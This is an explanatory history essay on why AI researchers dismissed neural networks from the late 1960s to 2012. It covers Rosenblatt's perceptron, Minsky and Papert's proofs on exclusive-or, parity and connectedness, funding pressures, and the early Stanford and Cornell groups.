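# The long dismissal of neural networks in AI research, from the perceptron critique to 2012

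## Neural networks, symbolic AI and the question of herding

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are set by a training procedure, not by hand. The procedure adjusts them until the program gives the right answers on a set of examples. The idea goes back to the 1940s, and nearly all of today's AI, including large language models, uses it. Yet for most of the period from the late 1960s to 2012, leading researchers in artificial intelligence and machine learning thought it unpromising. Interest revived in the 1980s, but much of the field then lost interest again.

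The researchers who dismissed neural networks were wrong about the method's prospects, but it is harder to say whether they were unreasonable. They may have read the evidence of their day correctly, copied one another, or lacked the computers to find out what neural networks could do. The answer also affects how much weight to give machine-learning researchers' opinions on the risks of AI, where outsiders again can see a field's opinions but cannot check the reasons behind them.

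### Units, weights and layers

Suppose a single unit takes input from two light sensors, one on the left and one on the right. Each sensor sends 1 when light falls on it and 0 when it is dark. The unit should switch on for a light on the left and stay off for a light on the right.

Each connection has a number called its weight. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold, here 0.5. The weights start at arbitrary values, here 0.2 for the left and 0.6 for the right. A light on the left gives 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.2, so the unit stays off when it should switch on. A simple learning rule corrects such errors by adding 0.4 to the weight of each lit input if the unit should have switched on, and subtracting 0.4 if it should have stayed off. The left weight therefore rises to 0.6. A light on the right also gives 0.6, so the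 unit switches on when it should stay off, and the rule lowers the right weight to 0.2. After these two corrections, the unit gets both cases right.

The first public demonstration of a neural network used much the same task. In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, presented his perceptron to the press in Washington by simulating it on an IBM computer. Olazaran (1991) collected newspaper reports of the event in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants. According to these reports, the program judged correctly in 97 of 100 trials whether a square lay on the left or right of its field of view. It could do little more than that. Olazaran points out that the perceptron compared images by how far they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the field.

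A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. In a multilayer network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so later units can respond to combinations that no single unit could detect. Training such a network is difficult because, when the final output is wrong, it is not obvious which of the earlier weights are responsible for the error. Backpropagation, the method researchers eventually adopted, passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change.

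A program for the left-and-right task needs only one line, which reports "left" if the left sensor is on. For problems this small, training a network looks absurd by comparison. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discusses a multilayer network that took 2,232 training repetitions to learn to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different. A programmer would find this task trivial. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly. For decades, people drew opposite conclusions from results like this. The case for training rests on tasks where nobody can write down the rule, such as recognising a face or a spoken word.

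### Two camps and one budget

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules written by people. Its best-known statement came in 1976 from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, who held that a system for manipulating symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The claim of necessity is the strong one. If any intelligent system must prove on analysis to be a symbol system, then a network of neuron-like units is at best one way of building such a system, and studying the units is studying the wrong level. Connectionism, the rival programme, tries to explain or build intelligence with neural networks.

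Some symbolic researchers did study learning. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, describes a program by Patrick Winston, a student of the symbolic AI founder Marvin Minsky at MIT, that learned from line drawings what an arch is: two blocks that do not touch and together support a roof. But the program learned a description in symbols that a person could read. Minsky himself wrote in 1968 that the problem of acquiring knowledge could wait until researchers better understood how to represent and use it, which for a connectionist meant postponing the whole subject.

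Neural network research and symbolic AI competed for the same resources. For ten years from 1964, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) supplied about 75% of US funding for AI, according to a study by James Fleck that Olazaran quotes. ARPA concentrated its money on a few laboratories, where a small group around Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy set the direction. Computers were so expensive that groups elsewhere could hardly compete. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute, one of the three main ones in the US, got a digital computer for its simulations only in 1964, late in its project.

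Papert, who with Minsky wrote the most famous critique of neural networks, later told the story as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. They got on well until "Lord DARPA" arrived with his coffers and the artificial sister decided to have the other killed. The tale is partly a joke at the connectionists' expense. But Papert also admitted to "some hostility" behind the critique, and wrote that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing money and effort go to uses of neural networks they considered misleading.

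Students went where the funding and computers were. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control of research funds, graduate programmes, journals and conferences in the 1970s and early 1980s.

### Chronology

The dates below follow Olazaran up to the late 1980s. Later dates follow Mitchell and "Between the Booms," a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*.

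| Years | Events |
|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | Rosenblatt proposes the perceptron. The US Navy funds it and announces it to the press. |
| Early to mid-1960s | ARPA begins to fund a few symbolic laboratories heavily. By the middle of the decade the main neural network projects are in trouble. |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*, which proves limits on networks with one learned layer. |
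| 1970s | Symbolic AI dominates. Work on neural networks goes on at the margins, more in Europe than in the United States. |
| 1986–1987 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show that backpropagation can train multilayer networks to useful effect. The NIPS conference begins. |
| Mid-1990s to 2011 | Machine-learning researchers increasingly prefer probabilistic methods and support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin using fixed rather than learned features. |
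| 2012 | A neural network by Hinton and two students wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a couple of years nearly all of computer vision switches. |

Papert (1991), in *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991*, recalled that the biological approach was "definitely dominant" when he first knew the field, and that the logical approach took over during the 1960s. So the field had been interested in neural networks before it first dismissed them.

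The image of a seesaw between symbolic AI and neural networks, used in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain as Basis* (2023), fits the 1960s and the 1980s. It fits the second decline poorly, because symbolic AI was also in retreat by then. Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and bottomed out around 1999. Within machine learning, statistical methods displaced neural networks.

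Citation counts show why the distinction matters. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018; available in English as *Neurons spike back*) compared the influence of about 65,500 publications on symbolic methods with that of about 106,300 on connectionist ones. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, but connectionist work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, exactly when the second decline is supposed to begin. The search terms explain most of this mismatch. The symbolic set comes from phrases such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", and neither set has a term for support vector machines or Bayesian networks. The comparison therefore shows connectionism overtaking symbolic AI but misses it losing ground to these newer methods. It also covers every field in a general science index, so an engineer applying a neural network to a practical problem counts as much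 as a machine-learning theorist. The second decline was real, but it was a loss of standing among machine-learning researchers and much narrower than the first.

### What counts as dismissal

Dismissal here means making work on neural networks harder for others, or telling them it was not worth doing, by refusing money, rejecting papers, steering students elsewhere or ridiculing the work. Choosing to work on something else does not count, because someone who spent the 1990s on decision trees may have had no view of neural networks at all.

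There are early examples of most of these. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural network papers out of *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 collection that became the standard survey of early AI, explaining that progress in that approach was "barely discernible". The organisers of the main AI conference of 1973 decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the field closest to neural networks. One scientist, whom the historian Pamela McCorduck did not name, called Rosenblatt "a real medicine man". Much later, Mitchell, who had worked in machine learning since the 1970s, said in a lecture that the community had "kind of scoffed at neural networks for several decades" before 2012. That is too strong for the whole period, since the same lecture covers the rebirth of neural networks in the 1980s, but it is an insider's admission about the attitude.

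Research on neural networks continued while the AI field dismissed them. Olazaran found that researchers carried on but moved away from AI towards neuroscience and psychology. According to Communications of the ACM, work also continued in engineering schools, where people who studied pattern recognition had never considered themselves part of AI. Knight nevertheless wrote in an introduction to connectionism that work on neural networks "came to a virtual halt" in the 1970s, and many short histories make similar claims. By the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks, so a computer science student could easily have believed that the subject was dead. During the second decline, neural networks were even in commercial use. In 1996 NCR built a neural-network system from Bell Labs for recognising digits into its cheque-reading machines.

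### Three explanations

Herding means adopting a view because others hold it, which makes the agreement look better supported than it is. If 100 researchers reject a method and 95 of them are relying on the word of the other five, the field has made only five judgements. This can be sensible for each of the 95, who cannot test everything themselves. In their survey of the economics of learning from others, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note that watching other people can pool information efficiently but can also block learning completely. Learning is blocked in what economists call an information cascade, where each person sees what earlier people chose and reasonably ignores their own evidence, which then never reaches anyone else.

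Common evidence means facts available to everyone that lead people to the same view without imitation. If every laboratory that trained a multilayer network had seen it fail, the laboratories would have agreed without consulting each other, but from outside this would have looked just like herding. Economists have had the same problem with financial markets. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) summary explains that empirical studies used to call it herd behaviour when investors made the same trades, although the investors might all have been reacting to the same public announcement. Counting the researchers who abandoned neural networks therefore does not show why they did so.

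The remaining explanation is limited money and hardware. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Training a neural network means multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this badly because it handles instructions one after another and fetches its data through a single channel. Symbolic AI had more suitable tools. Its main programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited logical expressions, and for most of the period up to the mid-1990s AI students had to learn at least one of them. On this account, a researcher could have believed in neural networks and still had no practical way to show that they worked.

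These constraints depended on opinion more than they appear to, however. No change of attitude in 1970 could have made a 2012 graphics processor available, but funding agencies award grants on somebody's advice. Even hardware followed fashion to some extent. Hooker notes that most of the specialised parallel machines built in the 1980s favoured logic programming. When a neural network group ran out of money, that explains why its work stopped, but not whether the funder based its decision on evidence or reputation.

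### Telling the explanations apart

All three can be true at once, and in different proportions in different decades. Four questions help to separate them in any one episode.

1. What was known at the time? Olazaran, following a school of sociology, holds that evidence always permits more than one reading, and that one side looks technically superior because it has won the argument. Taken literally, this would rule out common evidence as a full explanation before anyone had looked. Mitchell's view is more moderate: in the long run the methods that work best win, while in the short run personalities and powers of persuasion shape who works on what. The speed with which computer vision changed sides after 2012 favours Mitchell. But Olazaran is right that researchers read more into some results than they contained, and Papert conceded as much about *Perceptrons*, which people took as proof that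 the whole approach was dead.

2. Who had checked? A judgement from someone who had trained networks and watched them fail is evidence. The same judgement from someone who had heard about the failures adds little to it, however eminent the speaker.

3. Did people cite evidence or authority? A critic who names a theorem or an error rate invites others to test the claim, and one who says that everybody knows neural networks do not work does not. The record is patchy here, since much of it consists of recollections by people who had a stake in the outcome. Papert said openly that he was not a neutral observer, and Hinton, whose memories shape many accounts of the later years, was on the side that won.

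4. What did dissent cost? If a researcher who kept working on neural networks risked a grant, a publication or a job, then some of the apparent agreement was silence, and even people with good contrary evidence had reason to keep it to themselves. Olazaran describes the usual choice for the losers of a scientific controversy as accepting the winners' view or carrying on in near isolation.

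## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that the kind of machine Rosenblatt had made famous could not do certain simple-looking tasks without unreasonable computing resources. Popular histories often credit the book with ending the first period of neural network research. Its theorems are correct, but they don't cover all neural networks, and the book also includes opinions that Minsky and Papert had not proved.

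### Rosenblatt's machine and its learning rule

A simple perceptron has three kinds of units. Sensory units form a "retina", a grid of points that are each lit or dark. Each association unit receives signals from some of these points, usually a random selection, and switches on if their sum reaches a threshold. A response unit then computes a weighted sum of the association units' outputs to produce a yes or no answer. Training changes only the weights in this final sum, while the connections from the retina to the association units stay fixed.

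*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented the design in a psychology journal as a theory of how brains store information. In this theory, a memory is a change in the strength of many connections, so damage to part of the network weakens all memories slightly without erasing any.

The learning rule works as it did for the two light sensors, except that it changes each weight by the value of that weight's input instead of by a fixed 0.4. The University of Notre Dame's *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, illustrates the rule with two examples, the number 1, to which a unit must answer no, and the number 2, to which it must answer yes. The unit's first input is the number itself, and its second is always 1, so the second weight acts as an adjustable threshold. A positive total means yes, and a total of exactly zero counts as a wrong answer.

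Suppose the weights have reached −1 and −1, and the number 2 comes up. The total is 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3, which means no. The answer should be yes, so the rule adds the inputs, 2 and 1, to the weights, which become 1 and 0. The total for the number 2 is now 2, which is correct, but the total for the number 1 is 1, which wrongly means yes, so the rule corrects the weights again. Starting from weights of zero and alternating the examples, the unit needs 13 corrections. It ends with weights 2 and −3, which give −1 for the number 1 and +1 for the number 2.

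The convergence theorem guarantees that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The version proved in the notes, which Novikoff published in 1962, limits the number of corrections to R²/γ². R is the length of the longest input vector, and γ is the margin by which the correct weights separate the examples. For the two numbers above, the limit is 65.

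The proof treats the weights as an arrow too, and sets a lower and an upper bound on its length. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of the perfect weights, so after t corrections their length is at least tγ. But the rule corrects the weights only after a mistake, when the change is at an angle of at least 90° to the current weights. Each correction therefore adds at most R² to the squared length, so the length is at most R√t. Since tγ cannot exceed R√t, the rule makes at most R²/γ² corrections.

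The guarantee depends on the perfect weights existing. Whether they do depends on the association units, which the rule never changes.

### The publicity and Rosenblatt's own account

Newspapers made much more of the 1958 announcement than this. One headline in Tulsa, Oklahoma, described a thinking "Frankenstein Monster" designed by the Navy. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) gave three reasons for other scientists' hostility. One was the coverage by the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Another was the lack of mathematical rigour in the early reports, which he admitted. The third, perhaps the most important, was that critics took the perceptron for an invention when he meant it as a model of the brain.

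In his 1958 paper, Rosenblatt described his theory as the "first actual completion" of a bridge between biophysics and psychology, but he also identified a specific limit. The perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of one on the right, but it generally could not learn to "name the object left of the square", because that requires recognising a relation between two things. Rosenblatt compared its behaviour to that of brain-damaged patients and concluded that relations seemed to need a system "more advanced in principle".

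The 1961 book went further. It listed five deficiencies of perceptrons with a single layer of association units:

1. They might have to be excessively large.
2. They might take too long to learn.
3. They might depend too much on an outside trainer.
4. They generalised poorly. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina would have to learn again for the lower half.
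5. They were poor at separating a complex scene into its parts.

Rosenblatt blamed the size problem largely on the last of these. To add up a million digits, such a perceptron would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits. A machine that took one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 100 million states. Rosenblatt thought that machines with more layers or with feedback could solve most of the problems on the list, but he called separating parts the least understood.

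Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, had published a list of its weaknesses eight years before *Perceptrons* appeared. Minsky and Papert contributed mathematical proofs of some of them.

### Exclusive-or

The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, the task of switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights of the two inputs a and b and the threshold t. The unit switches on if its total is above t. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

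- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it must switch on, so a > t.
- With only the second on, it must switch on, so b > t.
- With both on, it must stay off, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold will work, however long the perceptron is trained.

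Two more units solve the problem. The first, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, switches on if at least one input is on. The second, with the same weights and a threshold of 1.5, switches on only if both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Total at the output | Output |
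|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Off |

The two middle units can have fixed connections, which makes them association units in Rosenblatt's sense. A perceptron whose random association units happened to include suitable ones could therefore learn exclusive-or with the ordinary rule. The proof applies to a single threshold unit with no association units in front of it. Popular accounts don't make this distinction clear. For example, Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, an exhibition page about the book, presents exclusive-or as one of the main flaws in Rosenblatt's design.

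### Order and parity

With enough association units, a perceptron can compute anything. It could have one unit for each figure that might appear on the retina and give each unit the right weight. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a set of notes for a machine-learning seminar, makes this point. But this would take too many units, since a retina of only 100 points has about 10³⁰ possible figures. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what perceptrons could do if each association unit was simple.

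Minsky and Papert's main measure of simplicity is "order". A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a figure, such as whether it is convex. Its order is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can compute it using association units that each receive input from at most k points. The order does not depend on the number of units or their weights.

Some questions that look hard have a low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A perceptron can test this with one unit for each set of three points in a line. The unit switches on if the outer two points belong to the figure and the middle one does not. If each unit that switches on adds −1 to the total and the threshold is just below zero, the perceptron outputs yes only when no unit switches on. Units that each receive only three points are therefore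 enough to test convexity, however large the retina.

Parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd, has the highest possible order, which means that at least one association unit must receive input from every point on the retina. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, explains why with a counting argument.

If every unit instead misses at least one point, each unit switches on for exactly as many figures with an odd number of lit points as with an even number. This is because all possible figures can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at one point the unit misses. The unit responds the same way to both, although one has an odd number of lit points and the other an even number. With four points, for example, there are eight odd figures and eight even ones, and a unit that switches on when exactly one of two chosen points is lit does so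 for four of each.

Since every unit has the same total over all the odd figures as over all the even figures, so does the weighted vote. But a perceptron that computed parity would have to give every odd figure a vote above the threshold and every even figure a vote at or below it. There are equally many odd and even figures, so the odd total would have to be larger. This contradicts the equality, so no perceptron can compute parity. The smallest case is exclusive-or, which is parity with two points.

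### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons also handle connectedness badly. Judging connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, is a more natural task for a visual machine than judging parity. Their simplest proof uses only four figures and applies to perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle of the retina.

Three long parallel bars, one above another, can form these figures. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is disconnected. If one link goes up and the other down, all three bars are connected.

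When both links are up, the figure is disconnected, so the perceptron's total must be at or below the threshold. Moving either link down by itself connects the figure, so each of these changes must raise the total above the threshold. If the bars are long enough, no association unit covers both ends. When both links move down, each unit near an end therefore responds just as it did when only that end changed. The total rises by the sum of the two increases and ends up even further above the threshold. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though the top bar is detached.

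This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as inputs. The figure is connected exactly when the two links differ, and the perceptron has no unit that can compare them.

Minsky and Papert extended the result to units that can each receive points from anywhere on the retina, up to a fixed number. No fixed number is enough for retinas of every size. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs units that each receive "many hundreds" of points. There are so many possible units of this size that a random selection is unlikely to include the right ones.

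A low-order perceptron can, however, compute a related quantity, the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. On a grid, this equals the number of lit points, minus the number of adjacent pairs of lit points, plus the number of lit two-by-two blocks, so no unit depends on more than four points. If none of the figures has a hole, the result is the number of pieces, which shows whether a figure is connected. In the example with the bars, each disconnected figure has a hole, which cancels out the extra piece.

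Minsky and Papert also objected to the way perceptron researchers used the convergence theorem. They argued that a real machine has a finite number of possible weight settings, so trying all of them would also succeed eventually, and the learning rule is useful only to the extent that it is faster. They stated that for some geometric tasks the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. For some tasks the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest also grows faster than exponentially, so beyond about 20 points no simple analogue device could store the weights. These results qualified Rosenblatt's guarantee but did not contradict it.

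### The "sterile" remark

None of these theorems rules out networks with more learned layers. The parity theorem requires some unit to receive every point, but that unit can be very simple. Suppose one middle unit switches on if at least one point is lit, another if at least two are lit, and so on. If the output weights alternate between +1 and −1, three lit points give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. This network extends the exclusive-or network and computes parity for a retina of any size, using only as many middle units as there are points.

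Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks were powerful. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, reproduces a passage from their book in which they observe that a universal computer could be built entirely from threshold units. They thought researchers could learn little from this, because the theory of perceptrons would not apply to such a machine. Being able to build a network with the right weights also does not mean that training can find them.

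Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks in a series of questions and answers. They reported that they had not found another really interesting class of multilayer machine, either through their own thinking or in their reading. They saw no reason why the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, should carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (excerpt on Quotewise), and added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem.

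O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was badly wrong as a forecast, but Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and asked others to test it. The shortened quotation leaves out both the label and the request.

Papert's later account of how he and Minsky worked is a better reason to distrust the remark. He recalled that both had studied perceptrons for years, yet they sometimes needed years more to prove one of their intuitions or to find that it was seriously flawed. Perceptrons were the simplest machines they could find, and they had studied multilayer networks much less, so their intuition about multilayer networks deserved even less trust.

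Rosenblatt had already begun to look into the problem. His 1961 book describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure" for training the connections from the retina to the association units. When correcting the final weights was not enough, the procedure chose association units partly at random and corrected them, favouring changes likely to help. It was much cruder than later backpropagation. Rosenblatt proved that, if the final weights were bounded and a solution existed, the procedure would find it in finite time with probability 1.

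Minsky and Papert's objection to the original convergence theorem also applies here, since a random search will eventually succeed too. Rosenblatt's simulations were slightly more informative. In small networks that had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, training the earlier connections could improve performance, but large and frequent changes made learning unstable. The evidence on multilayer training in 1969 was therefore too thin and mixed to support confidence either way.

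### Block's review

In a 1970 review, the mathematician David Block admired the book's "mathematical virtuosity" but objected that Minsky and Papert had taken the name "perceptron" in Rosenblatt's honour and then studied "a severely limited class of machines". He thought the title would be "seriously misleading" to a reader who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general. The seminar notes in *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* quote the review and agree with it, pointing out that Rosenblatt's own machines could have more layers, feedback loops or connections to another perceptron.

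Block was not a neutral reviewer, since Rosenblatt wrote in the preface to his 1961 book that Block's contributions deserved co-authorship of several chapters. But the book supports the complaint. It defines a perceptron broadly enough to include all these variations and devotes an entire part to multilayer and cross-connected machines.

The complaint is weaker as an objection to what Minsky and Papert chose to analyse. More than 200 pages of Rosenblatt's book deal with perceptrons that have a single layer of association units, mostly with fixed connections to the retina, and more was known about these machines than any others. Connectedness is also close to the problem of separating a scene into its parts, the weakness that Rosenblatt understood least. Their choice was fair, but it covered only part of what Rosenblatt meant by a perceptron.

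### How people read the book

Papert blamed the culture of AI for the belief that *Perceptrons* had proved neural networks a dead end. Researchers were looking for a single mechanism behind all intelligence, so they wanted to know whether neural networks were good or bad, whereas he and Minsky had asked what they were good for. According to Papert, more than half of the book was "pro-perceptron" and described things that nobody had known perceptrons could do.

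The book's theorems support this account better than its introduction does. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert called most of the writing on perceptrons "without scientific value" and said they would not usually name the works they criticised. They also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and that the results were "generally disappointing", with the machines doing well on very simple problems but quickly getting worse on harder ones. This may well have been true, but readers could not check a verdict on a hundred unnamed projects the way they could check the theorems, so anyone who repeated it was relying on Minsky and Papert's authority.

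In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert insisted that they favoured learning machines, but held that a machine can learn much at a useful speed only if it starts with a structure suited to the task. They opposed giving a hard problem to a large random network and expecting it to learn the solution through training alone.

Minsky and Papert defended their position in 1988, when they added a chapter to a new edition of their book. By then researchers had used backpropagation to train a multilayer network to compute exclusive-or, and connectionists regarded the old limits as obsolete. According to Papert, he and Minsky suggested in the new chapter that recent connectionist theory might rest on "quicksand", because its examples were all toy problems and nobody had shown by analysis that the networks would still work at a realistic size. He denied that faster computers explained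 the revival, arguing that the influential demonstrations could all have been run in 1970 "with ease".

Minsky and Papert had proved that the resources perceptrons need for some tasks become extremely large as the tasks grow, and they wanted evidence that multilayer networks did not have the same problem. That was a reasonable demand in 1988. But the theorems about order do not apply to networks whose middle units can receive input from the whole retina and learn from it, so the book did not show that backpropagation would fail on large problems. Later networks worked far better at large sizes than at small ones.

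In his foreword to the 2017 reissue of the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou asks what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers of the 1960s and 1980s had missed, and that deep learning is probably still missing. He finds this more interesting than whether the book killed perceptron research, which he considers the wrong question (Bottou, 2017).

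The claims that people have attached to the book differ greatly in how well the authors supported them:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or. | Proved. |
| Parity needs an association unit that receives every point, and connectedness needs larger units as the retina grows. | Proved for any weighted vote of association units. |
| Experiments with perceptrons had mostly disappointed. | Reported by Minsky and Papert, largely without naming the work. |
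| Extending perceptrons to many layers leads nowhere. | Conjectured in 1969, with an invitation to disprove it. Wrong. |
| Multilayer networks will scale badly. | Argued in 1988, without a theorem. Wrong as a general forecast. |
| No neural network can compute exclusive-or. | Added by readers. False, and the authors knew that layered networks could do it. |
| No method can train a multilayer network. | Added by readers. The authors had said only that they knew of no interesting learning theorem. |

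*Minsky and Papert's Analysis* lists both of the claims that readers added to the results in *Perceptrons* among the false conclusions people drew, and argues that these conclusions set the field back by more than a decade. But these conclusions can't explain how the decline began, because the main American laboratories were already leaving neural networks before the book came out.

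## Why American laboratories left neural networks in the 1960s

Three American groups built the main neural network machines of the early 1960s. Two of them had stopped before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, and Rosenblatt's group continued afterwards. The usual account that one book ended the field is therefore wrong about the order of events.

Most of the evidence on why the groups stopped comes from interviews with former members and their funders, which Olazaran conducted for his thesis some 25 years later. Neural networks had become popular again by then, so people who had abandoned them had a reason to make the decision look sensible. The surviving papers from the 1960s mostly support their recollections.

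### Widrow's group at Stanford University

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Marcian Hoff developed a learning rule in 1959. It changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the unit's total and the desired value, even when the answer is already right, whereas Rosenblatt's rule changes them only after a wrong answer. Widrow called a single unit of this kind an adaline and a machine with many such units a madaline. The largest madaline had 1,000 adjustable weights, each a resistor whose resistance the machine changed by electroplating.

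In the basic madaline, the units in the first layer learned, and their majority vote decided the answer. Suppose there are five units, the answer should be yes, and three of them vote no. The training procedure picks the one of those three whose total is closest to a yes and adjusts its weights in that direction. Changing one vote corrects the majority, so the procedure disturbs the rest of the network as little as possible. In 1962, one of Widrow's students found that the procedure could usually reach a solution if the machine was capable of one.

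The procedure depends on the fixed vote. Every unit counts equally, so it is easy to work out which one to correct. If the second layer also learns, the importance of each first-layer unit depends on weights that are still changing. In 1962 Widrow proposed adjusting the first layer first, and the second only if no combination of changes in the first gave the right output. He reported success with three units feeding a fourth, but he told Olazaran that with larger networks his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He gave this as the main reason he stopped.

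Widrow also had a more promising line of work in adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove unwanted parts of a signal. A single adaline without its threshold makes a good adaptive filter, and his group used one to build an antenna that learned to ignore signals from the direction of a jammer. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same learning rule to cancel echoes on long-distance calls and to correct distortion in modems, which by Widrow's account let a telephone line carry four times as much data. In 1986 the main professional body for electrical engineers gave him its Alexander Graham Bell prize for his contributions to telecommunications.

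Widrow remembered Hoff leaving for Intel in 1965 or 1966 as the turning point, but Intel was founded in 1968. Still, his group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, so it did change direction before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Widrow kept the learning rule and gave up only the attempt to build layered networks with it, and he did not move to symbolic AI.

### The Minos machine at the Stanford Research Institute

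The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, began with a visit from Rosenblatt, who toured American laboratories in about 1959 looking for people who could build better adjustable weights. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain, who knew electronic devices well, took up the problem. The Navy gave them a little money, and the Army gave them much more from April 1960.

Their machine, Minos, had more weights than any other neural network of the period. A set of lenses made 100 copies of the image, and each copy passed through a mask that picked out one feature. The resulting 100 signals passed through 6,600 weights, stored in magnetic cores, to 66 units that voted in groups of eleven, as in a madaline. The researchers had dropped Rosenblatt's random connections after biologists found that the first layers of a cat's visual system respond to particular features such as lines.

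The published results are limited. In one test, Minos had to learn 75 slides of military map symbols, five versions of each of 15 symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke down and training ended. The group measured performance only on the slides used for training, although a machine nearly always does worse on new ones. Because so much of the equipment was custom-built, the group had difficulty telling whether a poor result came from the method or the hardware. It could not check this by simulation until it got its own computer in June 1964.

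Nils Nilsson, who had joined the group to find out whether such machines would be useful once built, wrote in a 1965 book on learning machines that nobody knew an efficient way to train all the layers of a layered machine together. He later told Olazaran that he had worked on the problem without much progress, and that he thought the group had gone about as far as it could, though neural networks might be useful one day. Rosen remembered this theoretical problem as "most critical" and said that everybody knew about it.

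The Army contract ended in January 1966. By then some members of the group had become interested in the work of Larry Roberts at MIT, whose program turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them against stored descriptions of solid shapes. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members Lisp, and set out to build a mobile robot, later called Shakey, using symbolic methods.

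Getting funding for the robot took longer. Rosen said he needed between 18 months and two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. The group's past work on neural networks therefore counted against it even when it was applying to do something else. Rosen recalled that he eventually found a supporter in the Defense Department who hoped the robot might become a mechanical spy, a reason Rosen thought foolish.

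Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the change of direction. Minsky had consulted for the group a couple of times and knew Minos well, but nobody Olazaran quotes recalled him advising the group to stop. Peter Hart, who arrived in 1966, said the approach had by then "intellectually run out of esteem". He was describing its reputation, since he had come too late to take much part in the experiments, whereas Rosen and Nilsson had seen the difficulties themselves.

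### Rosenblatt at Cornell

Rosenblatt knew about the same obstacle. His 1961 book ended with a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently. He was fairly confident about most of them, but called two the "most baffling impediments": telling a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations.

Rosenblatt could be stubborn. Widrow once took an adaline to Cornell and had it solve a small problem in front of Rosenblatt and his students. By Widrow's account, the far larger Mark 1 perceptron struggled with the same problem. Widrow blamed its random first layer, which he thought broke up any structure in the image. Rosenblatt refused to give up the random layer because he believed the eye was wired at random.

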